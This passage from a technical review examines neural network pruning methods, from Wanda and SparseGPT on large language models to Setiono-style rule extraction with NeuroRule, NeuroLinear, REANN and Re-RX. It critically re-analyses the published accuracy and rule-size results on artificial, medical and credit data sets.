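$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

The second factor is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over a small set of sample texts. For example, a weight of 0.02 on an input that is usually around 50 contributes about 1 to the neuron's weighted sum, while a weight of 0.5 on an input around 0.5 contributes 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, while Wanda would delete the second.

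If the error is half the squared change in a layer's output, the curvature for $W_{ij}$ is $\|X_j\|_2^2$. The optimal brain damage score is then half the square of Wanda's, so both rank the weights in the same order. Setiono's product multiplies a weight by the one that follows it, whereas Wanda multiplies it by the norm of the input that feeds it. Like FERNN, Wanda compares only weights into the same unit, so its score doesn't need to include what follows the unit. It removes the same share of inputs from every unit, however little the unit matters.

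A rival method, SparseGPT, applies the idea of optimal brain surgeon to one layer at a time. It uses the sample texts both to choose which weights to delete and to correct the remaining ones, while Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged (*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, 2026).

### Where magnitude pruning stands now

Magnitude pruning does badly on large language models without retraining. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* reports a test that removed 60% of the 70 billion weights in LLaMA-3.1-70B. Magnitude pruning scored 35.5 on a measure of how much capability the model retained, compared with 64.6 for Wanda and 71.4 for SparseGPT.

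Much of that gap closes once the remaining weights are adjusted. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) removed two of every four adjacent weights from a range of models. They then adjusted the remaining weights one block of layers at a time, so that each block's outputs matched those of the original model on sample texts. The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven tests for magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, in that order.

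| Model (billions of weights) | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5) | 33.3 / 36.8 / 38.5 | 39.3 / 43.1 / 42.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7) | 41.2 / 59.2 / 60.8 | 61.5 / 61.5 / 61.6 |
| LLaMA-2 (13) | 49.9 / 53.7 / 55.9 | 53.5 / 56.5 / 57.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72) | 51.1 / 69.3 / 69.2 | 69.0 / 69.9 / 69.4 |

In the largest model, adjustment reduced magnitude pruning's deficit from 18 percentage points to about one. Wagner and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent advantage of elaborate scores came from making up for the lack of retraining, and that the choice of score matters less as models grow. But the kind of model evidently matters too, since magnitude pruning was still three to four points behind in the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model and level in a Qwen model half that size.

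*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, calls magnitude pruning "often surprisingly effective". It reports that scores based on second derivatives often give higher accuracy for the same number of weights, but that industry uses more complex methods less because they are harder to implement and less widely tested. *QK-Wanda* (2026) adapts Wanda's score to the part of a language model that determines which words the model attends to. At 80% sparsity, it clearly improved on Wanda in one model and did worse in another.

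Recent work has also cast doubt on the practice of judging all these scores by the damage measured immediately after deletion. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was practically useless after losing half its weights. Its perplexity was about 24,700, which means it was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among that many equally likely words. After retraining, it was about as good as models pruned by other methods, which had been far better before retraining.

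Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested this by training some 37,000 models. They typically removed half of each network's filters, choosing different ones each time, and compared the error before retraining with the error afterwards. In ResNet-56, a mid-sized classifier of small photographs, and in every larger network they tested, the error before retraining was almost unrelated to the error after it. Even a perfect measurement of the immediate damage would therefore have helped little in choosing what to remove. Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of modern tasks, and believe that the approach was nearly sound for the simple problems of the 1980s.

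Setiono's networks are much closer to those simple problems, and his method removes connections gradually, so the immediate damage is probably still a fair guide for them. They are also small enough that a user can test each connection directly by deleting it from a copy of the network, retraining the copy, and recording its accuracy. With 356 connections and 1,000 records, testing every connection once would probably take minutes on a modern computer.

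## How are rules read from the connections that remain?

In the salary and age example, pruning left 17 connections between seven inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. To turn this network into rules, Lu and colleagues first reduced each hidden unit's activation to a few values. They then worked out which of these values lead to each class and which inputs produce each one.

### What the seven inputs mean

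Lu and colleagues used a thermometer code for numbers. Each salary input equals 1 if the salary has reached that input's level, and 0 otherwise. For example, a salary of 60,000 sets the inputs for 25,000 and 50,000 to 1 and the inputs for higher levels to 0. They coded age the same way, in steps of ten years.

| Input | Equals 1 when | Hidden units it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | salary is at least 125,000 | 1 |
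| 2 | salary is at least 100,000 | 2 |
| 4 | salary is at least 50,000 | 3 |
| 5 | salary is at least 25,000 | 3 |
| 13 | commission is above zero | 1 and 3 |
| 15 | age is at least 60 | 1 and 3 |
| 17 | age is at least 40 | 1, 2 and 3 |

(At one point the paper describes input 17 as marking ages from 20 to 40, but the coding and the final rules both require it to mark ages of 40 and over.)

Input 3, which marks salaries of at least 75,000, is missing, although the true rule has a boundary there. Commission takes its place because it is zero at exactly those salaries.

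Only 18 of the 128 possible input patterns can occur, apart from a few others that random noise in the training data may produce. This is because the salary and commission inputs distinguish six salary bands and the age inputs distinguish three age bands. For those 18 patterns, hidden unit 1 can have at most nine different activations, unit 2 four and unit 3 twelve.

### Grouping the activations

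Lu and colleagues reduced the activations further by clustering them, one hidden unit at a time:

1. The first record's activation starts the first cluster.
2. Each later activation joins the nearest cluster if it lies within a distance ε of the activation that started it. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
3. After the last record, each cluster takes the average of its members as its value.
4. The network classifies the training records again, using the cluster values in place of the activations.
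5. If accuracy is now too low, the user makes ε smaller and repeats the process.

(In the paper, step 2 adds each activation to the running total of the newest cluster, even if it has joined another one. This is presumably a slip.)

The result can depend on the order of the records. Suppose ε is 0.6 and the activations are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If 0 comes first, the other two join it and there is one cluster, with a value of 0. If −0.5 comes first, 0 joins it but 0.5 is too far away, so there are two clusters, with values of −0.25 and 0.5.

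With ε = 0.6, Lu and colleagues found three values for unit 1 (−1, 0 and 1), two for unit 2 (0 and 1) and three for unit 3 (−1, 0.24 and 1). The network kept its accuracy with these values.

### From hidden units to classes

Three, two and three values make 18 combinations, which is few enough to list. The table gives the Group A output for each combination. The Group B output is 1 minus the Group A output.

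| | Unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = −1 | Unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = 0.24 | Unit 2 = 0, unit 3 = 1 | Unit 2 = 1, unit 3 = −1 | Unit 2 = 1, unit 3 = 0.24 | Unit 2 = 1, unit 3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 = −1 | **1.00** | **0.93** | 0.11 | **0.92** | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Unit 1 = 0 | **1.00** | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unit 1 = 1 | **0.89** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Group A has the larger output in the five cells in bold, and three rules cover them:

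- Unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1.
- Unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 1 and unit 3 is −1.
- Unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is 0.24.

Every other combination belongs to Group B.

The approximate weights can also be estimated from the outputs. Weights of −4.1, −7.7 and −6.2 from the three hidden units to the Group A output reproduce all 18 numbers to within about 0.01. A high activation in any of the units therefore lowers the Group A output, and unit 2 has the largest effect. When unit 2 is 1, the other two units must both be −1 to outweigh it, which gives a sum of 4.1 − 7.7 + 6.2 = 2.6.

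These weights show why the accuracy check matters. If an activation in unit 2 is 0.5 away from its cluster's value, replacing it with that value changes the weighted sum by about 3.9, which could take an output from 0.88 to 0.13. A tolerance of 0.6 is far too loose to be safe in general. It worked here because the activations that mattered were close enough to the cluster values.

### From inputs to hidden units

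Only five of the eight activation values appear in the three rules. For each of these five, Lu and colleagues listed the inputs that produce it:

| Activation | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|
| Unit 1 = −1 | Some commission; or no commission, salary below 125,000 and age 40 to 59 |
| Unit 2 = 0 | Salary below 100,000 and age under 40 |
| Unit 2 = 1 | Salary of at least 100,000; or age of at least 40 |
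| Unit 3 = −1 | No commission; or salary of at least 25,000 and age of at least 60 |
| Unit 3 = 0.24 | Some commission, salary of at least 50,000 and age under 40; or some commission, salary below 25,000 and age of at least 60 |

The last step is to replace the unit values in each class rule with the input conditions that produce them. The first class rule requires unit 2 to be 0 and unit 3 to be −1. One set of conditions produces the first value and two sets produce the second, which gives two candidate rules. One is "salary below 100,000, under 40 and no commission". The other can never apply because it requires a person to be both under 40 and at least 60.

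The second class rule gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates. Four contradict themselves, for example by requiring both some commission and none, and two of the remaining four are special cases of the other two. The third class rule gives four candidates, of which three are impossible. Of the 14 candidates in total, four survive:

1. Salary below 100,000, no commission, under 40: Group A.
2. Salary of at least 25,000, some commission, 60 or over: Group A.
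3. Salary below 125,000, no commission, 40 to 59: Group A.
4. Salary from 50,000 to 100,000, under 40: Group A.

Everyone else is in Group B.

### Do the rules match the true function?

The network can distinguish only 18 kinds of person, so one small table is enough to check the rules. For each kind, the table lists the true group and which numbered rules, if any, assign that kind of person to Group A.

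| Age | Under 25,000 | 25,000–50,000 | 50,000–75,000 | 75,000–100,000 | 100,000–125,000 | 125,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | B | B | A (rule 4) | A (rules 1 and 4) | B | B |
| 40 to 59 | B | B | B | A (rule 3) | A (rule 3) | B |
| 60 or over | B | A (rule 2) | A (rule 2) | B | B | B |

The rules match the true function in every cell, except at exact boundaries. For example, the true function includes people under 40 with a salary of exactly 100,000, but the rules leave them out.

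Rule 1 is unnecessary because rule 4 covers everyone it covers. Rule 1 requires zero commission, and nobody earning less than 75,000 has zero commission, so it applies only to people under 40 who earn between 75,000 and 100,000. In the final rewriting, the substitution also made rule 4 require a nonzero commission, which limited it to salaries below 75,000. Lu and colleagues dropped this condition from the printed rule. The omission is harmless but makes rule 1 redundant.

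The match also depends on the link between salary and commission. A 65-year-old who earns 140,000 and receives commission belongs to Group B under the true function, but rule 2 assigns them to Group A. The artificial data contains no such person, so accuracy on that data cannot reveal the problem. Someone who reads the rule and knows how salaries work at a particular company might notice it immediately.

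### How good is the comparison with a decision tree?

C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from a decision tree, needed 18 rules for the same task. Eight of them describe Group A and can be compared with the network's four, since both sets assign everyone else to Group B by default. The network's rules are easier to read, because there are fewer of them and some of the eight contain irrelevant conditions, such as a house value of at most 705,560 or a loan above 237,756.

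But the network had an advantage over C4.5, because Lu and colleagues had already cut salary at multiples of 25,000 and age at multiples of ten, and every boundary in the true function falls on one of these cuts. The thresholds in the C4.5 rules, such as 98,469 and 45,910, suggest that C4.5 received the raw numbers and had to find the boundaries itself in noisy data. If Lu and colleagues had cut salary at multiples of 30,000 instead, the network could not have recovered the true function exactly either. The network's rules are therefore short partly because of how the inputs were coded.

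A harder task from the same series, Function 4, also depends on education, which has levels from 0 to 4. The network learned this function only partly. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, its five rules show which people it misclassifies. One rule assigns people of 60 or over with education level 0 or 1 to Group A if they earn less than 75,000. The true function also requires them to earn at least 25,000. In a test of 10,000 records, 89.4% of the people this rule put in Group A belonged there. Another rule assigns people under 60 with the same education levels to Group A if they earn between 50,000 and 75,000. This rule is wrong for those aged 40 to 59 with level 0, and 78.3% of the people it put in Group A belonged there.

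### Losing the combinations

Hruschka and Ebecken (1998), in *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, tested a modified version of the extraction method on real data. They clustered the activations of each class separately and wrote one rule per class, which listed the permitted ranges for each hidden unit. On measurements of iris flowers, the network was right in 98% of cases and the rules in 97%. On weather records of wet and dry fog, the figures were 89% and 80%.

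The method failed on diabetes data. The network had eight hidden units and classified 82.6% of the test cases correctly, but the rules were right in only 41% of cases, well below the 65% achieved by classifying everyone as negative.

Hruschka and Ebecken blamed distributed representation, in which the hidden units jointly encode the answer and no single unit reveals it. Their form of rule fails if, for example, one class produces the activation pairs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and the other produces (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each unit takes both values in both classes, so separate lists of ranges for each unit cannot distinguish the classes. A table of combinations like the one Lu and colleagues used can distinguish them.

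Hruschka and Ebecken then trained a decision tree on the hidden activations of another diabetes network, which had three hidden units and was right in 78% of test cases. The tree gave a rule that used only two of the activations and was right in 76.3% of cases. These results are stronger evidence against describing each hidden unit separately than against the original method. They also don't test pruning, because Hruschka and Ebecken selected the inputs with a genetic algorithm and didn't describe removing individual connections.

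### When a hidden unit still has too many inputs

A hidden unit with 15 binary inputs could receive 32,768 different input patterns, too many to list in a readable table. For such a unit, Setiono uses hidden-unit splitting, which means training and pruning a new network to predict the unit's activation value.

Suppose clustering has reduced the unit's activations to three values. The new network has the unit's 15 inputs, a new hidden layer and three outputs, one for each value. For each training record, the target is 1 for the output that matches the record's cluster and 0 for the other two. The rules extracted from this network describe when the original unit takes each of its three values. Splitting ends when every unit has few enough inputs or when a new network no longer simplifies anything.

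Lu and colleagues report that most of the problems they solved did not need splitting. The exception they mention is a genetic classification problem with 60 attributes. Setiono also used splitting on a signal processing task, and reported reasonably compact rules with high accuracy on both kinds of data.

Splitting adds another layer of intermediate rules for the reader to follow, and each new network can introduce errors. If three hidden units each need a new network, and each network gives the right activation value for 97% of records, up to 9% of records could have at least one wrong value.

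Some units are also hard to express as if-then rules. For example, a unit that switches on when at least five of its ten inputs are 1 is simple as a weighted sum, with ten equal weights and one threshold. Describing it with rules that each list the inputs that must be 1 takes 252 rules, one for every choice of five inputs. Splitting may organise these rules better, but it cannot reduce their number once they refer only to the original inputs, so the weighted sum is the better explanation for a unit like this.

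### Keeping the weighted sum

Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* keeps the weighted sum of inputs in its rules. Their earlier method required binary inputs, so the user had to divide each numeric input into intervals before training. NeuroLinear accepts continuous inputs, scaled to between 0 and 1, and its rules contain conditions such as "2 × age + 3 × salary is less than 10". Setiono and Liu call these rules oblique because the boundary is a slanted line on a graph of age against salary. Separate conditions on age and salary produce only horizontal and vertical boundaries.

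Setiono and Liu's worked example uses 13 attributes of each of 297 patients from Cleveland to decide whether a patient has heart disease. The full network had 26 inputs, including one for thresholds, four hidden units and one output, for a total of 108 connections. They trained it on 90% of the patients and pruned it while keeping training accuracy at 85% or more. Ten connections and two hidden units remained.

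The first hidden unit has a single input, which is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the second has seven inputs. The paper gives most attributes only code names, but their order and ranges match the data set's documentation.

| Input to the second hidden unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| Chest pain unrelated to angina | 0.90 |
| Typical angina | 1.76 |
| Resting blood pressure (scaled) | −1.35 |
| Angina during exercise | −0.61 |
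| ST depression, a drop in part of the heart trace during exercise (scaled) | −1.73 |
| Upward slope in that part of the trace | 0.84 |
| No major blood vessels coloured by fluoroscopy, an X-ray test | 1.28 |

To group the activations, Setiono and Liu replaced the fixed distance ε with a statistical test called Chi2. The algorithm sorts a unit's activations and starts with a separate interval for each value. It then repeatedly merges the two neighbouring intervals whose mixtures of classes are most alike, measured by

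$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j}\frac{(A_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the number of records of class $j$ in interval $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if both intervals had the same mixture of classes. Suppose two neighbouring intervals hold ten patients each, with eight sick in one and seven in the other. The statistic is about 0.27, so the intervals are good candidates for merging. With nine sick in one and two in the other, it is about 9.9, and merging them would discard useful information. The algorithm gradually raises the limit for merging but never makes a merge that would give records from different classes the same combination of intervals.

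Chi2 divided the first unit's activations at 0.77, which separates men from women, and the second unit's at 0.05 and 0.47. The rules for the classes were short:

- If the second unit is in its top interval, the patient has no heart disease.
- If the second unit is in its middle interval and the patient is a woman, she has no heart disease.
- Otherwise, the patient has heart disease.

Because the hyperbolic tangent always increases, a condition on an activation is also a condition on the weighted sum behind it. An activation of at least 0.47 means a sum of at least 0.51. After converting blood pressure ($B$) and ST depression ($D$) back to their original units, Setiono and Liu obtained this condition for the first rule:

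$$71.02\,x_4 + 138.20\,x_6 - B - 47.83\,x_{14} - 21.87\,D + 65.93\,x_{18} + 100.36\,x_{22} \ge -53.95$$

The remaining $x$ terms are the yes-or-no inputs, in the order of the table above. The second rule uses the same sum with a lower limit of −90.07 and applies only to women.

The rules were as accurate as the pruned network, at 86.14% in training and 80.00% in testing. They classified 24 of only 30 test patients correctly, so one more mistake would have lowered test accuracy by more than three percentage points.

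### Is a seven-term inequality still readable?

In the form above, hardly. But moving the yes-or-no inputs to the other side turns it into a points system. The patient's score is

$$B + 21.87\,D$$

and the rules predict no heart disease if this score is at or below a limit. The limit starts at 53.95 for a man and 90.07 for a woman, and each fact about the patient changes it:

| Fact | Change in the limit |
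|---|---|
| Chest pain unrelated to angina | +71.02 |
| Typical angina | +138.20 |
| Angina during exercise | −47.83 |
| Upward slope in the heart trace | +65.93 |
| No major vessels coloured by fluoroscopy | +100.36 |

Suppose a man has a blood pressure of 130, an ST depression of 1 and chest pain unrelated to angina. None of his major vessels are coloured, and the other facts don't apply. His score is 151.87 and his limit is 53.95 + 71.02 + 100.36 = 225.33, so the prediction is no heart disease. If the X-ray test had coloured a vessel, his limit would have been 124.97 and the prediction would have been heart disease.

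In this form, a doctor can check each term separately, because a fact changes the limit by the same amount whatever the other facts are. The term for typical angina looks odd. Although typical angina is a classic symptom of heart disease, it raises the limit more than any other fact and so counts most strongly towards classifying a heart as healthy. This may reflect how doctors selected these patients for testing, and it is a good reason not to apply the rules to the general public.

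The points system also exposes a problem in Setiono and Liu's analysis. To show how the rules differ between the sexes, they compare men and women for whom none of the listed facts apply. The rules diagnose no heart disease in a woman in this group if her score is at most 90.07, and in a man if his is at most 53.95. But the lowest blood pressure in the data is 94, so none of them can have a score that low. The rules diagnose heart disease in everyone in this group, so the difference in limits has no effect.

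Setiono and Liu count 24 combinations of the yes-or-no inputs, each with its own limit. They seem to have overlooked the input for blood vessels, which doubles the number to 48. Six of the 48 combinations have a limit below 94, so every patient with one of them receives a diagnosis of heart disease.

The example is also simpler than usual, because only one hidden unit has a weighted sum with several terms and the other just passes on the patient's sex. If two or three hidden units each had a long sum, a patient would have several scores, and the diagnosis would depend on how they combine. Setiono and Liu trained 100 networks on each of five data sets and compared the average number of rules with that of C4.5rules.

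| Data set | Rules, C4.5rules / NeuroLinear | Accuracy, C4.5rules / NeuroLinear |
|---|---|---|
| Australian credit approval | 14.6 / 6.6 | 84.2% / 83.6% |
| Boston housing | 15.2 / 3.1 | 83.8% / 80.6% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 12.9 / 5.7 | 75.5% / 78.2% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 8.9 / 2.9 | 95.3% / 95.7% |
| Sonar targets | 9.7 / 7.0 | 85.6% / 85.4% |

The differences in the number of rules were all statistically significant, but none of the differences in accuracy were. Counting rules favours NeuroLinear, though, because one of its conditions can contain many terms. The sonar data has 60 continuous attributes, and seven rules with dozens of terms each would be much harder to follow than ten ordinary ones. Setiono and Liu don't report the number of terms. The number of rules also varied widely between runs on the heart data, averaging 5.7 with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a user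 may not get a rule set as simple as the one in the worked example.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) describes an experiment in which users solved problems with decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. Users of decision tables answered more accurately and faster and felt more confident, and participants voted the tables easiest to use.

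This suggests that another step can follow rule extraction. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) started with rules that an algorithm had extracted from a neural network and redrew them as tables and diagrams. In the salary and age example, the 18-cell table is easier to check than the four rules and makes the redundant rule obvious.

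Continuous measurements such as blood pressure can't usefully be put in a table, which would need a column for every value, but they can be kept apart from the yes-or-no facts. In *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2008) developed a method whose rules never mix the two kinds of attribute in a single condition. In this form, the heart disease rules would first identify a group of patients by their yes-or-no facts, then give an inequality with two terms. For example, men with chest pain unrelated to angina and none of the other listed facts would be classified as not having heart disease if blood pressure plus 21.87 times ST depression is at most 124.97.

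## How much accuracy is kept, and how small do the networks become?

On small tables of data, pruned networks with roughly five to twenty connections classify new cases about as well as decision trees do. How much pruning reduces accuracy is less clear, because few studies report how well the same network classified new cases before pruning. In one that does, Kamruzzaman and Hasan found a loss of 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points on three data sets.

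### Eight artificial tasks

Lu and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks from the artificial series that includes Function 2, their salary and age example. For each task, they trained a network on 1,000 records, pruned it and tested it on another 1,000. They ran the decision-tree program C4.5 for comparison. The table gives the percentage of records classified correctly.

| Function | Test, pruned network | Test, C4.5 | Training, pruned network | Training, C4.5 |
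|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 96.8 |
| 6 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 94.4 |

On the test records, the networks beat C4.5 on three tasks, tied on one and did worse on four. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, against 94.5% for C4.5. Some differences could easily be chance, such as C4.5's eight and nine fewer mistakes in 1,000 on Functions 6 and 9. The networks were clearly better on Function 2, with no mistakes against 40, and probably better on Function 4, with 71 against 103. C4.5 had its largest lead on Function 7, with 64 mistakes against 86.

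In their introduction, Lu and colleagues write that rules extracted from networks "usually have a lower classification error rate" than rules from decision trees. The network rules did better on three of eight tasks, which doesn't support this claim. Later in the paper they call the two approaches comparable, which fits the results better.

Seven of the eight networks did better on the test records than on the training records, which is unusual. The likely reason is that the training data contained random noise and the test data apparently did not, since even a network that had learned the true rule could hardly have scored 100% on noisy records. The test therefore measures how well each method recovers a clean rule from noisy examples. C4.5's average accuracy fell from 96.7% in training to 94.5% in testing, so it had probably fitted some of the noise. The pruned networks seem to have avoided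 this, which favours pruning, although real test data would contain noise too.

The table has no column for the networks before pruning, but pruning cannot have lowered accuracy on new records for Functions 1, 2 and 3, where the pruned networks scored 100%. On the other five functions, pruning continued until accuracy had fallen almost to the 90% threshold, and the networks were less accurate than C4.5 on four of these five. With a higher threshold, they might have matched C4.5 on some of those four.

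On Function 4, the network was more accurate than C4.5, and its rules were easier to read. It produced five rules for Group A, while C4.5rules produced ten, one of which depended on the make of a person's car. The network's rules used only attributes that appear in the true function. But Lu and colleagues print rule sets for only two of the eight tasks and give the number of connections for only one. They also appear to report a single network per task, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on the random starting weights.

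### How far do the networks shrink?

The share of connections that pruning removes varies widely between studies. Kamruzzaman and Islam ran REANN, which grows a network and then prunes it, ten times on each of three data sets. The table gives their average network sizes, with Function 2 for comparison.

| Data | Connections before pruning | Connections after pruning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
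| Function 2 (one network) | 356 | 17 | 95% |
| Breast tumours | 18.1 | 5.8 | 68% |
| Diabetes | 30.0 | 19.4 | 35% |
| Contact lenses | 14.7 | 12.1 | 18% |

These percentages depend heavily on the network's starting size. Most of the 86 coded inputs for Function 2 were irrelevant to the answer, while REANN adds hidden units only as needed and so has fewer superfluous connections to remove. The number of connections left is more informative for someone who wants to read the network. The diabetes network has 19.4 connections on average, slightly more than the Function 2 network, although pruning removed a much smaller share of its connections.

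Goh and Abidi's independent tests removed at most about half the connections, which is closer to REANN's results than to the 95% in the salary and age example. One of their data sets was the same set of 24 contact lens patients that Kamruzzaman and Islam used. Its four attributes all matter, so there is little to prune.

Setiono obtained unusually small networks on artificial problems, namely contiguity (counting the separate runs of 1s in a string of bits), parity and the MONK's problems. These are good tests of a pruning method because the correct answers are known and other researchers had already tried to find small networks for them. Results on them are only weak evidence of accuracy on messy real records.

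Parity also shows that a small network doesn't necessarily give short rules. Changing any one input changes the answer, so pruning can't drop any inputs without ruining the network. With eight inputs, expressing "the number of 1s is odd" as if-then rules takes 128 rules, one for each odd pattern, with eight conditions each. The second MONK's problem is similar. A case belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value, which takes 15 rules with six conditions each. Hassibi and Stork's pruned network solved it with 15 weights. The sentence "exactly two of the six" is far easier to understand than either the rules or the network, which look equally simple if we only count rules and weights.

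### Breast tumours, diabetes and contact lenses

Researchers often test rule extraction on a set of 699 breast tumours from Wisconsin. Doctors graded nine features of the cells in each sample, such as clump thickness, from 1 to 10, and the classifier must classify the tumour as benign or malignant. About 65.5% of the tumours are benign.

Setiono (1996), in *Extracting rules from pruned neural networks for breast cancer diagnosis*, reported rules that correctly classified more than 95% of both training and test cases, as accurate as the pruned networks they came from. Peña-Reyes and Sipper (1999), in *A fuzzy-genetic approach to breast cancer diagnosis*, report that Setiono's simplest system had one rule with two conditions and correctly classified 95.42% of cases. Another, with three rules averaging four conditions each, correctly classified 97.14%.

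Peña-Reyes and Sipper found their own rules with a genetic algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm searched directly for fuzzy rules by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates. In a fuzzy rule, a condition such as "clump thickness is low" can be partly true. Their best single rule scored 97.07% and their best set of three rules 97.80%.

The three-rule systems differ by only four or five of the 683 tumours that Peña-Reyes and Sipper used. Their figures are also the best of 120 runs and include tumours that the algorithm had trained on. When they held back half the tumours for testing, the average score on that half was 94.73%. This is close to Setiono's figure, so there is no sign on this data set that extracting rules from a network made them more or less accurate.

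*Generating concise and accurate classification rules for breast cancer diagnosis* (Setiono, 2000), a later paper, improved the accuracy of both the networks and the rules by first choosing relevant inputs and dropping tumour records with missing measurements. Choosing inputs first makes the later pruning easier. The effect of dropping incomplete records is harder to judge, because it can also make the test easier, and a hospital would still have to diagnose patients whose records lacked a measurement.

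Kamruzzaman and Islam trained networks on the first 350 tumours and tested them on the other 349. Their smallest network had one hidden unit and five connections, and it classified 96.28% correctly. The rule they extracted classifies a tumour as benign if its scaled values are at most 0.6 for clump thickness, 0.5 for bare nuclei and 0.3 for mitosis, and as malignant otherwise. The rule had the same accuracy as the network.

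This network is a linear classifier. The hidden unit's weights to the two outputs are 3.0354 and −3.0354, so one output rises as the other falls, and which is larger depends only on whether a weighted sum of three inputs is above some limit. Logistic regression separates two classes in the same way, and an absolute-value penalty can reduce it to a few inputs. It can therefore produce this kind of model without training and pruning a neural network, although it might have chosen different inputs.

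For comparison, Kamruzzaman and Islam list accuracies of 95.3% for C4.5 and 94.71% for CART, both programs that grow decision trees. REANN classified between three and six more tumours correctly than these programs. The comparison also favours REANN, because its figure comes from the smallest of ten networks and they give no average accuracy for all ten.

The gap is wider on the diabetes data, where REANN scored 76.56%, CART 72.4% and C4.5 70.9%. On 384 test cases, that is about 16 more correct answers than CART and 22 more than C4.5. The extracted rule classifies a person as negative if their scaled glucose level is at most 0.64 and their scaled age is at most 0.69, and as positive otherwise.

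Pruning removed none of the network's eight inputs, but the extracted rule uses only two and is as accurate as the network. The other six inputs evidently made no difference to the number of correct answers, so most of the simplification came from rule extraction. A decision tree with two questions can express the same rule exactly, so C4.5 and CART did worse because of how they chose their trees. A tree limited to two or three questions might have done as well as the network.

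REANN's perfect score on contact lenses is the least convincing of its results. Kamruzzaman and Islam say they trained on the first 12 patients and tested on the other 12. But the standard file lists patients by age group, with the oldest group, the presbyopic patients, as the last eight. In that order, the training data would have included no presbyopic patients, yet two of the extracted rules apply only to them, so either the order was different or the rules drew on the test data. Two of the eight printed rules are also redundant, because they only add an age to the conditions of a rule that gives the same answer.

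### Credit applications

Credit scoring is a more realistic use for readable rules, because lenders often have to explain why they turned someone down. In 2003, Baesens and colleagues used credit data to compare NeuroRule with Trepan, which builds a decision tree by querying a trained network, and Nefclass, which extracts fuzzy rules. In *Application of a rule extraction algorithm family based on the Re-RX algorithm*, Hayashi (2016) cites their study for the finding that extracted rules are only slightly less accurate than the network.

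Hayashi tested several later methods on four credit data sets, including two that Baesens and colleagues had used, with 3,123 and 7,190 customers of financial institutions in the Benelux countries. All four versions of Re-RX, the method that Setiono, Baesens and Mues developed for mixed attributes, start by pruning a network:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer and prune it.
2. Keep only the inputs that remain and the training records that the pruned network classifies correctly.
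3. Grow a decision tree on these records, using only the yes-or-no and other discrete attributes, and turn it into rules.
4. If a rule covers many records but makes too many mistakes, repeat the process for those records with attributes that the rule does not yet use.

Hayashi's variant, Continuous Re-RX, lets the tree use numeric attributes as well. Hayashi tested each method by dividing the data into ten parts, holding out each part in turn, and repeating the whole process ten times. This procedure is much more reliable than the single split used in the studies of REANN and NeuroRule.

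| Data | Re-RX: accuracy / rules / conditions per rule | Continuous Re-RX: accuracy / rules / conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| German | 71.8% / 45.1 / 9.4 | 75.2% / 39.6 / 9.1 |
| Australian | 86.1% / 15.4 / 6.2 | 86.9% / 14.0 / 6.0 |
| Benelux 1 | 70.2% / 43.2 / 7.6 | 72.5% / 48.4 / 7.5 |
| Benelux 2 | 71.7% / 54.4 / 7.8 | 74.7% / 75.9 / 8.0 |

These rule sets are long. On the largest data set, Continuous Re-RX produced about 76 rules with eight conditions each, or about 600 conditions, which is more than most people could check by hand. Another variant, which first removed records that several networks misclassified, produced 28 rules and was about two points less accurate.

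The gains over trivial classifiers are also small. About 70% of the German applicants were good credit risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. Re-RX used 45 rules and was less than two percentage points more accurate. That is a small improvement for so many rules, although accuracy isn't the only measure that matters, since approving everyone would catch no bad risks.

On the Australian data, larger rule sets gain almost no accuracy over a single yes-or-no question. One method in Hayashi's comparison extracted two rules of one condition each from a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier. Together the rules amount to one yes-or-no question, which is about as readable as a model can be, and they classified 85.6% of applicants correctly. Continuous Re-RX used 14 rules with about six conditions each and reached 86.9%, or nine more of the 690 applicants.

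Hayashi also lists published results for classifiers that don't produce readable rules. On the Australian data, the best of these reached 91.97% accuracy, about five points above Continuous Re-RX. The figures come from separate studies, some of which tested their classifiers differently, so part of the gap may be unrelated to readability.

The comparison leaves out a decision tree grown directly on the same data. Re-RX uses the network to choose inputs and remove awkward records, but a decision-tree program then generates the rules. Without a result for that program alone, readers cannot tell how much the pruned network contributed.

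### Would a model that is readable from the start have done as well?
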